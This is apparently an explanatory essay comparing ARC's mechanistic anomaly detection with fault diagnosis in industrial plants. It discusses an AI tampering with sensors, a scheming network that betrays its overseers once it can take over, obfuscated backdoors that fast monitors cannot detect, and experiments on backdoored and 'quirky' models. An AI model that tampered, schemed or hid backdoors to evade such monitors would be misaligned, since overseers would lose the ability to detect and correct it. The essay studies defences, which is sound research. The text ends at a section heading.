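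The toy network has only one output, so b cannot be removed from the residual without losing the tampering term. A real network has millions of activations, far more than the sensors on any plant, and the main obstacle there is that nobody knows E. On a plant, rain falls during the healthy recording, so the engineer can find its direction from that recording even without a rain gauge. A clever defence that nobody has thought of does not appear in the trusted set, and if it did, the explanation could include it and it would not raise an alarm. New defences also share no direction that an engineer could learn from one and apply to the next.

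Both of ARC's ideas for not flagging harmless novelty therefore rely on finding something that all successful defences share and tampering lacks, rather than on describing the new defence.

### Two sensors and the event they share

Xu says the aim of one idea is for the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but to be in the vault for any reason. Filan tested this with a case in which the AI has to beat the devil at chess to keep the diamond. Xu agreed that winning at chess was probably a different mechanism from the usual one of building a wall. The monitor should ignore that difference and check only the last part of the chain, from the diamond to the camera.

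One sensor is not enough to tell where that last part begins. The causal chain might run from an AI's plan to a wall, then to a safe diamond, then to the camera, and every link is equally a cause of the picture. ARC proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the network's account of the world, the chains leading to the picture and to the weight reading meet at the diamond, so "the diamond is safe" is their nearest shared cause.

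In Xu's version, the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor is on half of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in 25% of cases. In fact both are on in 50% of cases because the diamond sets off both. The difference, 0.25, is their covariance, and any good explanation of the trusted data has to account for it. The test builds on ARC's earlier one:

1. Collect the partial explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which both sensors are on in the trusted set.
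2. For a new input, keep only those that explain why the camera is on and also explain why the plate is on, each taken separately.
3. From these, choose the one that accounts for the least of the connection between the two sensors, and raise an alarm if it leaves that connection unexplained.

Suppose a clever new defence saves the diamond. To explain the camera and the plate separately, a partial explanation has to include the link from the defence to the safe diamond. It already has to include the rule that variation in the diamond's safety makes the two sensors vary together, because that rule accounts for their covariance in the trusted data. The link and the rule together explain the connection between the sensors, so the new defence doesn't raise an alarm.

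Suppose a robber tampers with both sensors. A partial explanation can include the fact that tampering turned the camera on and the fact that it turned the plate on, but leave out the rule that tampering makes the two vary together. If both sensors go wrong at once in only one trusted case in a thousand, leaving out this rule loses about 0.1% of the explanation on the trusted set. On the new input, it leaves the whole connection between the sensors unexplained, so the monitor raises an alarm.

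In ordinary logic, explaining why each sensor is on also explains why both are on. Covariance propagation can separate the two because it tracks the covariance as its own quantity. Each sensor is on half the time, so when it is on, its value is 0.5 above its average. When both are on, the product of these deviations is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A partial explanation can account for each deviation without including any argument for their product. This works because, as described earlier, a heuristic estimator does not have to draw a conclusion until it is given an argument for it.

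In Xu's example, a robber is on the way and there are five levers, each of which costs a dollar to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, the fourth turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will flip levers 4 and 5 for two dollars. To pass the two-sensor test, it would have to spend three dollars on the wall, because only the wall turns on both sensors by protecting the diamond.

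The trusted set has to include cases where the diamond is missing. If the diamond were always present, both sensors would always be on, their covariance would be zero, and a partial explanation could leave out the diamond's effect on the covariance as easily as the effect of tampering. Engineers also need varied data to identify a plant.

The test may also miss a fake diamond. A good replica reflects light into the camera and presses on the plate, so both readings come from one object in the usual way. ARC originally argued that a replica is an anomaly because of how it got there, but the two-sensor test excludes that history by design. Two sensors may therefore identify only "something that looks and weighs like a diamond". ARC notes that the real world has many more relationships than two sensors can measure, and further sensors might narrow the event down.

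Filan also objected that a capable AI that wants the diamond to appear safe will turn on both sensors, so its intention is a single cause of both readings. Xu replied that an explanation would need more detail, because wanting the sensors on does not turn them on, and the AI still has to interfere with each one separately. He conceded that "the AI wanted it, so it happened" sounds like a valid argument, and that he found this area confusing. ARC put the two-sensor proposal on hold until it had a clearer idea of how explanations work, though it thought the proposal looked plausible for methods like cumulant propagation.

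### Half-completed tampering

The other idea is based on what happens when the AI carries out only part of a plan. If it honestly defends the diamond but leaves out half of its actions, the robber may succeed, and then all the sensors show an empty vault. If it tampers with the sensors but leaves out half of its actions, some sensors may show the diamond while others show that it has gone. Matolcsi calls this the fragility of sensor tampering, and describes it as ARC's current proposal for separating tampering from harmless novelty.

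The lever example shows the difference:

| Levers flipped | Camera | Pressure plate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, which build the wall | Diamond | Diamond |
| Any two of 1, 2 and 3 | No diamond | No diamond |
| 4 and 5, which tamper with the sensors | Diamond | Diamond |
| Only 4 | Diamond | No diamond |
| Only 5 | No diamond | Diamond |

The monitor would need a network that predicts what the sensors will show after any set of actions. It would remove different actions from the AI's plan and predict the sensor readings each time. If any part of the plan would lead to readings that contradict one another, the monitor would treat the plan as tampering. It does not need a trusted set that contains every kind of defence, so nanobots should not raise an alarm merely because they are new.

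Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he has four objections. He worries least about the number of combinations. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, but he expects an efficient search to avoid checking them all. In simple cases, a few random subsets would be enough. If one action in the plan tampers with the camera and another tampers with the plate, half of all subsets contain exactly one of the two, so ten random subsets would miss the contradiction only about once in a thousand times.

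A second objection is that nobody has worked out how heuristic explanations would help. If the AI wrote its plans in English, an experimenter could delete half the sentences and see how the predictions changed. If the plans were in some internal code, the experimenter could still make rough deletions or add noise to the AI's activations. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising, but they do not need an explanation of the network. The idea seemed to him like a later addition to ARC's programme, made once it was clear that the original method would flag harmless novelty, though he invited correction from anyone who knew the history better.

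Matolcsi also points out that the AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If it carried out only half of the hiring, the deception would probably either succeed or not happen at all, and the cameras would agree in both cases. ARC might respond by deleting parts of the explanation rather than parts of the plan. The explanation of why the plan works would include one statement about the hired people altering the first camera and another about them altering the second, so deleting one would expose the contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how such deletions would work for an honest plan. An honest defence succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he had no idea whether the predicted picture would stay consistent without that fact.

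In the remaining case, the monitor wrongly flags an honest AI. Suppose a robber tries both to steal the diamond and to tamper with the cameras, and the AI protects the diamond and every camera. With half of its actions missing, the AI protects only half of the cameras, and the robber tampers with the others. The sensors then contradict one another, which triggers the flag. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

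The two-sensor test should do better here, because the diamond is in the vault and causes both readings in the usual way. When the AI hires people to tamper with the sensors, both ideas depend on dividing the explanation into suitable parts. If "the hired people did what the AI paid them to do" counts as one part, neither idea can separate the effect on the camera from the effect on the plate. Neither yet has a rule for how to divide the explanation.

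### A betrayal for the usual reason

A deceptive network raises the opposite worry, that harmful behaviour may not count as new. Matolcsi argues that a schemer behaves well in training and later betrays its overseers for the same reason, which is that it always takes the action most useful for gaining power. A narrow definition of the usual reason would cause many false alarms, while a broad one might include the betrayal. He adds that the network may already have done small subversive things in training that nobody noticed, in which case the betrayal would not be entirely new.

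Filan raised a similar point with Xu. A military command facing its first mutiny has to think about problems it has never considered, as does a person learning chess. Their reasoning stays the same only if it is described very generally. At that level of generality, "wait until you can take over, then do it" is also a single, unchanging way of reasoning.

Christiano answers the objection that deceptive reasoning might already be part of the explanation. Suppose the network decides on every input whether to tell the truth or turn against its overseers, and always tells the truth on trusted inputs. A full explanation includes this decision and how the network reaches it, but a partial explanation can replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and account for the trusted behaviour just as well. If the network decides to lie on a new input, the constant is wrong and the partial explanation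 does not account for the output. ARC's test uses whichever plausibly good explanation accounts for the least, so one such explanation is enough to raise an alarm.

A small network shows how this works:

y = h·a + (1 − h)·10

Here a is 10 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is gone, and h is the network's decision, with 1 for honesty and 0 for lying. On trusted inputs, h is always 1, so the output equals a. On a new input, the diamond is gone and the network lies, so a = 0, h = 0 and the output is 10. The full explanation, which includes the rule for choosing h, predicts 10 and leaves no residual. The partial explanation, with h fixed at 1, predicts 0 and leaves a residual of 10.

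This answers the claim that a shared motive is enough to hide a betrayal. The answer still holds if the network has occasionally misbehaved on trusted inputs. For example, if it lied on one trusted input in 10,000 and ε is one in 1,000, an explanation with h fixed at 1 still accounts for enough of the trusted behaviour to qualify. If small acts of subversion were common in training, that explanation would not qualify, and Matolcsi's concern would remain.

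The reply also assumes that the network contains something like h. A schemer might never decide between honesty and lying as a separate step. It might only calculate which action would gain it the most power, and in training the result would be a different helpful action each time. The partial explanation would then have no constant to put in place of the decision. It would have to rely on the fact that the most power-seeking action in training is always a helpful one, without also including the cases in which this stops being true. Nobody has shown how to construct such an explanation. Matolcsi writes that he never really understood why ARC believed there had to be a dividing line that catches the betrayal without many false alarms.

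Fixing constants in this way also produces the false alarms described earlier. If the trusted set contains no robberies, "nobody tries to steal the diamond" is as constant as "tell the truth". A partial explanation can fix either one, so the clever defence raises an alarm as well as the lie. ARC suggests that these false alarms may be acceptable when the purpose is to catch deception. An AI that protects a diamond must be free to use new defences against new threats, but a deception monitor could flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine. They would then have to pick out the lie from the harmless cases before the network's action took effect.

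## Which anomalies can be detected and told apart

A fault is detectable if it changes at least one residual, and isolable if the pattern of changes across several residuals distinguishes it from other faults. Isolability lets someone reviewing an alarm identify its cause. For a plant with a linear model, engineers can check both properties before a fault occurs.

### Fault signatures in a plant

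With a single level sensor, a leak, a faulty inlet meter and a faulty level sensor all gave a residual of −3 litres. A second level sensor lets the engineer tell some of these causes apart. The plant model still predicts a gain of 5 litres in 10 seconds. The engineer can now calculate three residuals: each level sensor's gain minus the predicted 5 litres, and the difference between the two sensors.

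| Fault | Gain on sensor 1 | Gain on sensor 2 | Sensor 1 − model | Sensor 2 − model | Sensor 1 − sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 0.3 L/s | 2 L | 2 L | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 reads 3 L low | 2 L | 5 L | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Sensor 2 reads 3 L low | 5 L | 2 L | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Inlet meter shows 2.0 L/s when 1.7 is flowing | 2 L | 2 L | −3 | −3 | 0 |

If both sensors show 2 litres and the flow meters are sound, the tank has a leak. If only one sensor shows 2 litres, that sensor is at fault. Engineers call a table of these patterns a fault signature matrix, though they usually mark only which residuals respond, not by how much. The residuals' signs and sizes can also help tell faults apart. On a graph of the first residual against the second, a leak of any size moves the point along the diagonal, while a fault in one sensor moves it along an axis.

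The faulty inlet meter has the same signature as the leak, because it makes the prediction that both sensors are compared with wrong. The engineer can still tell the two faults apart by shutting the inlet and outlet valves. The leak keeps draining 3 litres every 10 seconds, but a meter whose error is proportional to the flow reads correctly when nothing is flowing. This is a simple case of active diagnosis, in which the engineer chooses the plant's inputs to make faults easier to distinguish.

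*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) defines isolability for one pair of faults at a time. Fault i is isolable from fault j if some residual responds to i but not to j. In the table, the leak is isolable from a fault in sensor 1 because the second residual responds only to the leak. The sensor 1 fault is also isolable from the leak, because the third residual responds to it but not to the leak. Some other pairs are isolable in only one direction.

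Sheikhi and colleagues give a stricter test, which treats all the other faults as further disturbances for the residual to ignore:

fault i is detectable if rank [H Fᵢ] > rank H

fault i is isolable from all others if rank [H F̃ Fᵢ] > rank [H F̃]

H describes how the plant's unknown state and the disturbances enter the equations, Fᵢ describes how fault i enters them, and F̃ describes how all the other faults do. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. A fault passes the test if no combination of the ignored influences could produce its effect on the equations.

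The leak fails the stricter test because two level sensors that both read 3 litres low give the same readings as a leak. The signature table therefore identifies a leak only on the assumption that a single fault is present. To give every fault its own residual, even when several occur together, a plant needs at least as many measurements as faults.

### Signatures in the toy network

The toy network y = a + b + 10·ReLU(t − 1) has the explanation "y equals a", so its explanation residual is y − a. If a monitor can read b and the ReLU term separately, each provides another residual, because both should be zero.

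| Input (a, b, t) | Output | y − a | b | 10·ReLU(t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10, −10, 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 10, 0, 0, with a wrong cause for a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two inputs have the same explanation residual, but the extra residuals show that the inputs used different routes. On the third input, both unused routes are active and their effects cancel, so only the extra residuals respond. Two faults would cancel in the same way in a tank with one level sensor if a leak removed 3 litres while the sensor began to read 3 litres high.

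These signatures do not show which route is harmful. The numbers would be the same if b stood for tampering and the last term for a new defence. An engineer can label a row "leak" because physics determines what a leak does to the equations, but labelling b or t this way requires first studying what the network uses them for.

The last input leaves no residual. Suppose again that a stands for an undisturbed diamond, and a thief makes a equal 10 while the vault is empty. The anomaly then acts through the route that the explanation covers. Similarly, a thief could take water from the tank's supply pipe before it reaches the inlet meter. The meter would correctly show a lower flow, the gain in volume would match the prediction, and the monitor would raise no alarm. To detect the theft, the engineer would need a meter at the pump and an equation for the pipe.

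An explanation of a network can also include earlier steps in the computation. If the network calculates a as p + q, and q is always zero on trusted inputs, a residual for q would detect a thief who made q nonzero. But the explanation can't include anything that happens before the network receives its input. If a replica of the diamond produced the same input as the real one, every activation would be the same, and no monitor of the network could detect the difference.

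In that case the network has no information that anything is wrong. ARC hopes to detect the cases where it does. Christiano has stated the assumption behind this hope, which is that if every small heuristic argument that explains the network's behaviour in training also applies to a new input, then the network has no information that anything strange is happening. For the input with a nonzero q, the small argument "y equals a" still applies, but "a equals p" does not. Under this assumption, this anomaly would therefore count as detectable if somebody finds the second argument.

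Christiano calls this claim fuzzier and more philosophical than the technical problems in the plan. He suggests looking for counterexamples, and disagrees with the objection that the claim may be true by definition because nobody has a separate test for what a network knows. One counterexample would be a network that seems to know the difference between two mechanisms that no heuristic argument can separate. A more direct one would be a plausible case in which training produces a network that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, and no heuristic argument can separate this from normal behaviour. If ARC learned to find explanations, it could also test the claim on planted backdoors.

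### Locating a fault that nobody has seen

To build a signature table for a plant, engineers normally need to know in advance how each fault enters the equations. According to Sheikhi and colleagues, engineers who have only recordings of a healthy plant usually assume that any fault will enter through an actuator or a sensor. They can learn from the recordings how actuators affect the plant, and a sensor fault adds an error to that sensor's reading. Researchers have done relatively little work on isolating other faults, such as leaks, from data alone.

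Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, tried a compromise on a simulated plant in which water flows through two tanks in turn. Sensors measured the level in each tank and the flow out of each. He assumed that the engineer knew which quantities appeared in each equation, such as a tank's outflow and its level, but not how they were related. He trained neural networks to learn these relationships using only fault-free data. Each of the seven residuals was the difference between a sensor reading and a prediction of it from certain other signals.

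| Residual | What it predicts | From what | Leak in tank 1 | Clog in the outlet of tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Outflow from tank 2 | Level in tank 2 | No change | Clear change |
| r₂ | Outflow from tank 1 | Level in tank 1 | No change | No change |
| r₃ | Outflow from tank 2 | Outflow from tank 1 | No change | Brief change |
| r₄ | Level in tank 2 | Level in tank 1 | No change | Clear change |
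| r₅ | Outflow from tank 1 | Inflow to tank 1 | Clear change | No change |
| r₆ | Level in tank 1 | Inflow to and outflow from tank 1 | Clear change | No change |
| r₇ | Level in tank 2 | Inflow to tank 1 | No change | Small change |

To locate a fault, Jung looked for equations shared by all the residuals that clearly changed. For the leak, r₅ and r₆ share the water balance of tank 1, which the leak had broken, and the equation for the sensor that measures the tank's outflow. For the clog, r₁ and r₄ share the relationship between level and outflow in tank 2, which the clog had altered, and the equation for that tank's level sensor. Counting the brief change in r₃, which the monitor did not do, would have ruled out the level sensor. In each case a technician would have had two places to look, although no network had been trained on data from a leak or a clog.

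The leak also shows the danger of ruling out a fault because a residual did not respond. In theory, r₇ should have responded, which would have left the water balance as the only candidate. Jung suggests that the network behind r₇ was not accurate enough. A monitor that treated the lack of response as evidence would have ruled out the water balance, the one equation that the leak violated.

The residuals can locate faults because each network receives only certain signals. For example, r₆ adds a learned change in level to the previous estimate of the level, but Jung deliberately did not give the network that estimate as an input. With it, the network could have learned to calculate the outflow from the level, and r₆ would then also have responded to faults in that relationship.

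Jung's later work automates the choice of signals and applies the method to the air path of an engine on a test bench. The procedure starts from a graph of which variables appear in which equations, and searches it for sets with one more equation than unknowns. In tank 1, for example, the water balance, the relationship between level and outflow, and the level sensor's equation are three equations with two unknowns, the level and the outflow, so the extra equation provides a residual. Jung notes that an ordinary anomaly detector trained on healthy data, by contrast, can detect a new fault but gives little information about its cause.

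Locating unknown faults in this way requires no examples of the faults, but it does require a correct division of the machine into parts. A neural network's wiring is fully known, but it doesn't provide a useful division, because the activations obey it on every input. Residuals based on the wiring would therefore always be zero, as they are for a perfect copy of the network. The monitor needs a graph of the mechanisms that the network uses on trusted inputs, which requires splitting the network into mechanisms.

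Researchers have no agreed way to divide a neural network into parts for analysis, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Single units are a poor choice because they often respond to several unrelated things. In early 2025 the most popular method was sparse dictionary learning, which trains a small second network to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. When researchers replaced some of the activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million items, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. For a monitor, whatever the dictionary misses is model error, which could contain an anomaly.

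The contents of a dictionary also depend on the data used to build it. Dictionaries built from general text mostly lacked a good item for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries built from chat conversations had one. Likewise, a dictionary built from trusted inputs might have no items for b or t. Sharkey and colleagues add that these dictionaries describe activations, not the mechanisms that produce them. An item for "undisturbed diamond" might be active without showing whether the network had arrived at it in the usual way, and a monitor would need that information when a equals 10 for the wrong reason. Researchers also lack a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, the basic unit they are trying to find.

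### Weights that trusted behaviour does not need

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look at which weights each output depends on instead of dividing the network into parts. They treat the trained weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. A small step in a sharp direction substantially raises the loss on trusted inputs, while a small step in a flat direction hardly changes it. Ordinary testing would probably expose a hidden mechanism that worsened performance on trusted inputs, so they conclude that such a mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions.

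The toy network shows the idea if its fixed numbers become adjustable weights:

y = w₁a + w₂b + w₃·ReLU(t − 1), with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 10

The direction w₁ is sharp because changing it changes the output on trusted inputs. The directions w₂ and w₃ are flat because b and the ReLU term are zero on those inputs, so changing either weight leaves the output the same. For a trusted input with a = 10, the output's sensitivities to the three weights are (10, 0, 0). For the input with t = 2, they are (0, 0, 1). The dot product of these vectors is zero because the two outputs are sensitive to different weights.

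To test an input on a real network, Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to all the weights and record the loss after each one, both on trusted inputs and on the new input. Since nobody has supplied a correct answer for the new input, they measure its loss against the network's own original answer. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is roughly

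Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ gᵀΣg′, with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

Here g and g′ are the gradients, which list how sensitive each loss is to each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. This H is different from the one in the rank conditions. β and γ are positive settings that limit how far the weights move. The weights move furthest in flat directions, where moving them harms trusted performance least.

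The orthogonality proposition says that if g lies entirely in sharp directions and g′ entirely in flat ones, then

gᵀΣg′ = 0

This follows because Σ has the same principal directions as H, so it scales each direction without mixing sharp and flat parts. In this ideal case, the loss on an anomalous input would be uncorrelated with the loss on every trusted input under random changes to the weights.

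Real gradients leak across the boundary, with some of their strength in both kinds of direction. Keenan and colleagues therefore derive a weaker condition for detection:

R²A > 1

R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with those of normal inputs than with those of anomalous ones. A measures how much more the anomalous gradients lie along flat directions than the normal ones do. The condition was checked on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits, after a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern was added. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the gradients' strength for normal inputs, but the same share took 1,605 directions for backdoored inputs. R²A was 1.15.

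That margin is narrow, because after taking the square root, losses on normal inputs correlate with trusted losses only about 7% more strongly than losses on backdoored inputs do. The calculation assumes that all the gradients point the same way along every direction, which makes the backdoor as hard to detect as possible. But backdoored inputs were less well aligned with trusted inputs than normal inputs were, so the real gap may be wider. The covariance formula also assumes that the trusted loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of real neural networks. Keenan and colleagues offer the theory as geometric intuition and leave open whether larger networks have the same geometry.

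The argument is most convincing for weights that only the hidden mechanism uses. A mechanism can also reuse weights that trusted behaviour depends on. This doesn't harm trusted performance if the weights stay the same. In the toy network, an input with a = 10 for the wrong reason has sensitivities (10, 0, 0), the same as a trusted input. A deceptive network that planned its lies with the same reasoning it used for honest answers might also depend largely on sharp directions.

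The method can separate some anomalies from one another. The toy network's sensitivities for b = 10 are (0, 10, 0), which have nothing in common with those for t = 2. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two backdoors, each with its own trigger and fixed reply. They drew a map that placed inputs close together when their losses were strongly correlated. Inputs for the two backdoors formed separate groups, both away from the normal inputs. Since the two replies used different words, some of the separation may come from the wording rather than the mechanism. As with b and t, someone would still have to examine each group to find out whether it was harmful.

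### Limits on defence against backdoors

Natural faults do not try to avoid detection, whereas an adversary may.

ARC has studied the adversarial case as a game between an attacker and a defender. In the version by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the players use functions that answer yes or no to each input:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function from a given class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
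2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the honest function on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, along with a full description of the function, and must decide which it is.

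The defender judges one input at a time, like the monitor in ARC's plan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the network alone will detect. The defender has a chance here because the trigger is random. If every function in the class outputs yes on exactly one input, an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an honest function that outputs yes only on the trigger and a backdoored one that outputs yes only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs yes on one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess.

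With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. If it is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million, the product is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. If ε is one in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing. Large neural networks can fit a great many arbitrary answers, so this result protects them only against very rare backdoors.

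The winning strategy resembles system identification. The defender collects the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered outputs. The defender then learns a new function from this sample and uses it to predict the output on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the original function's actual output.

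In general this takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn quickly from examples, and that none exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of reasonable size. The second proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that no fast method can distinguish two that behave identically. The attacker's honest circuit uses a secret key to give random-looking answers. The backdoored circuit gives the opposite answer on the trigger and the same answers everywhere else. Even when given the circuit and the trigger, a fast defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always detect the backdoor.

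Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast method can protect every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

Decision trees, in contrast, have a fast defence that examines only how the tree reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that comes after k tests handles one input in 2ᵏ. If a backdoor may alter at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, the numbers of tests that the honest and backdoored trees apply to the trigger must add up to at least 40. Otherwise, the backdoor would affect too many inputs. If the honest tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random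 input in 1,000 reaches a leaf 20 or more tests deep, so the backdoored tree almost always applies more than 20 tests to the trigger. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes more than 20 tests.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. It needs no sample of other inputs and takes no longer than running the tree once. They had hoped a similar defence would work for formulas built from AND and OR gates, by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read, a researcher who helped with the work, found a counterexample. With three variables, the honest formula is "x₃ and x₂". The backdoored one is "(x₁ or (x₃ and x₂)) and x₂", which gives a different answer only when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. Longer versions with n variables still differ from the honest formula on a single input, yet every gate receives each possible combination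 of signals at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is true on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, so a defence might work if it first found the right way to rewrite the formula.

Unlike the attacker in this game, a deceptive network need not have a random trigger. Its bad behaviour arises from its architecture and training, and might appear on exactly the inputs where it is hardest to detect. Christiano and colleagues are also wary of defences that learn a new function, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the network that computes whether it is still in training, but they have few examples of these. The people who train a network do have access to the whole training process, which the defender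 in the game lacks. A full record of training might help them find a trigger, much as the original key would let a defender easily find the one in the obfuscated circuit.

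## What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to use a full heuristic explanation to detect anomalies. ARC's best estimators are for networks with random weights. In 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that nobody had provided serious evidence for the idea.

Experimenters have used substitutes for heuristic explanations that are easier to compute. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) mostly used statistics that describe a network's activations. Keenan and colleagues used how each output depends on the network's weights. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a second, smaller language model.

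| Experiment | In place of the plant model | In place of the residual | In place of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | The usual pattern of activations on trusted prompts | Distance from that pattern | A name in the prompt that makes the model answer by a faulty rule |
| Keenan and colleagues | The losses on trusted inputs as the weights change slightly | How weakly the loss on the new input moves with them | A trigger that sets off a backdoor |
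| *SpecGuard* | The small model's predictions | How often the large model rejects them | A trigger that sets off a backdoor |

### A normal distribution as the model

A common substitute for an explanation is a normal distribution. The experimenter runs the network on trusted inputs and calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its activations. A new input with activations x gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

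√((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is 2.1 if both activations rise to 2, but 8.9 if one rises to 2 and the other falls to −2, because the two normally move together.

Gustafsson uses the same calculation to combine several correlated residuals from a plant, after the plant model has removed the effects of the commands and the plant's state. Raw activations, by contrast, change with the input, so the distribution has to treat all ordinary variation in the inputs as noise. It describes which activations are usual, but not why they lead to good outputs.

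### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, created a test by fine-tuning (further training) a language model to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The statement "12 + 14 = 40" is false under both rules, so when the model rejects it for Bob, the answer is right but comes from the faulty rule, which makes it a mechanistic anomaly.

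Mallen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the model's internal signals on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Since both groups are harder than the questions used for fitting, a good detector has to be insensitive to difficulty, just as a good residual is insensitive to disturbances.

Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors could do well on this test just by noticing that the prompt did not say "Alice". So they used 16 names for characters who, like Alice, answer correctly and 16 for characters who, like Bob, follow the faulty rule. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names, with questions from the easiest quarter. The test used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, with questions from the hardest quarter. In a comparison on one model, the extra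 names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic and on questions about other subjects. Besides raw activations, they tried several other features:

- attribution, an estimate of how the answer would change if part of the network had a different activation, such as its trusted average
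- probe shift, which estimates how far similar changes could mislead a simple classifier trained to read the model's answer from its activations
- the items of a sparse dictionary that were active
- the model's sensitivity to a rephrased question that suggests a different answer

They turned these features into scores using several methods, including the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest trusted neighbours. For dictionaries, they also counted the active items that had never been active on trusted prompts.

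Their measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With activations and the Mahalanobis distance, the average was 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Rephrasing the question did no better than guessing. The averages across all detectors varied greatly by task:

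| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors scored low on three of the tasks (hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions) because Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character, so there was little to detect. Llama had learned to do so for populations and for positive and negative texts, but the detectors still did badly on those tasks.

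The science questions also show how a disturbance can hide a fault. By accident, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Every test question therefore differed from the trusted ones in a way unrelated to Bob. Even on Mistral, the average AUROC was only 0.52.

The most encouraging result was that the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.83 on Mistral for questions on which the two characters would give the same answer, slightly better than the 0.79 it averaged where the answers differed. The activations therefore contained a signal that was absent from the answers. That signal may have come partly from the kind of name rather than the faulty rule, because in modular addition Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for the two characters, yet the detectors still separated them well, averaging 0.88.

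Using several detectors did not help much, because most of them failed on the same tasks and in the same layers. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, at 0.99 with that of the dictionary count, and at only 0.60 with that of an attribution-based detector. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, but simply combining the two kinds of feature brought no improvement. Two residuals on a plant help isolate a fault only if they respond to different things, which most of these detectors apparently do not.

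Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that learn from the unlabelled test inputs as well as the trusted ones. The best of these reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Such detectors are suitable when operators can collect anomalies and improve the monitor over time, but not when the first anomaly could be a disaster.

### Losses that move together

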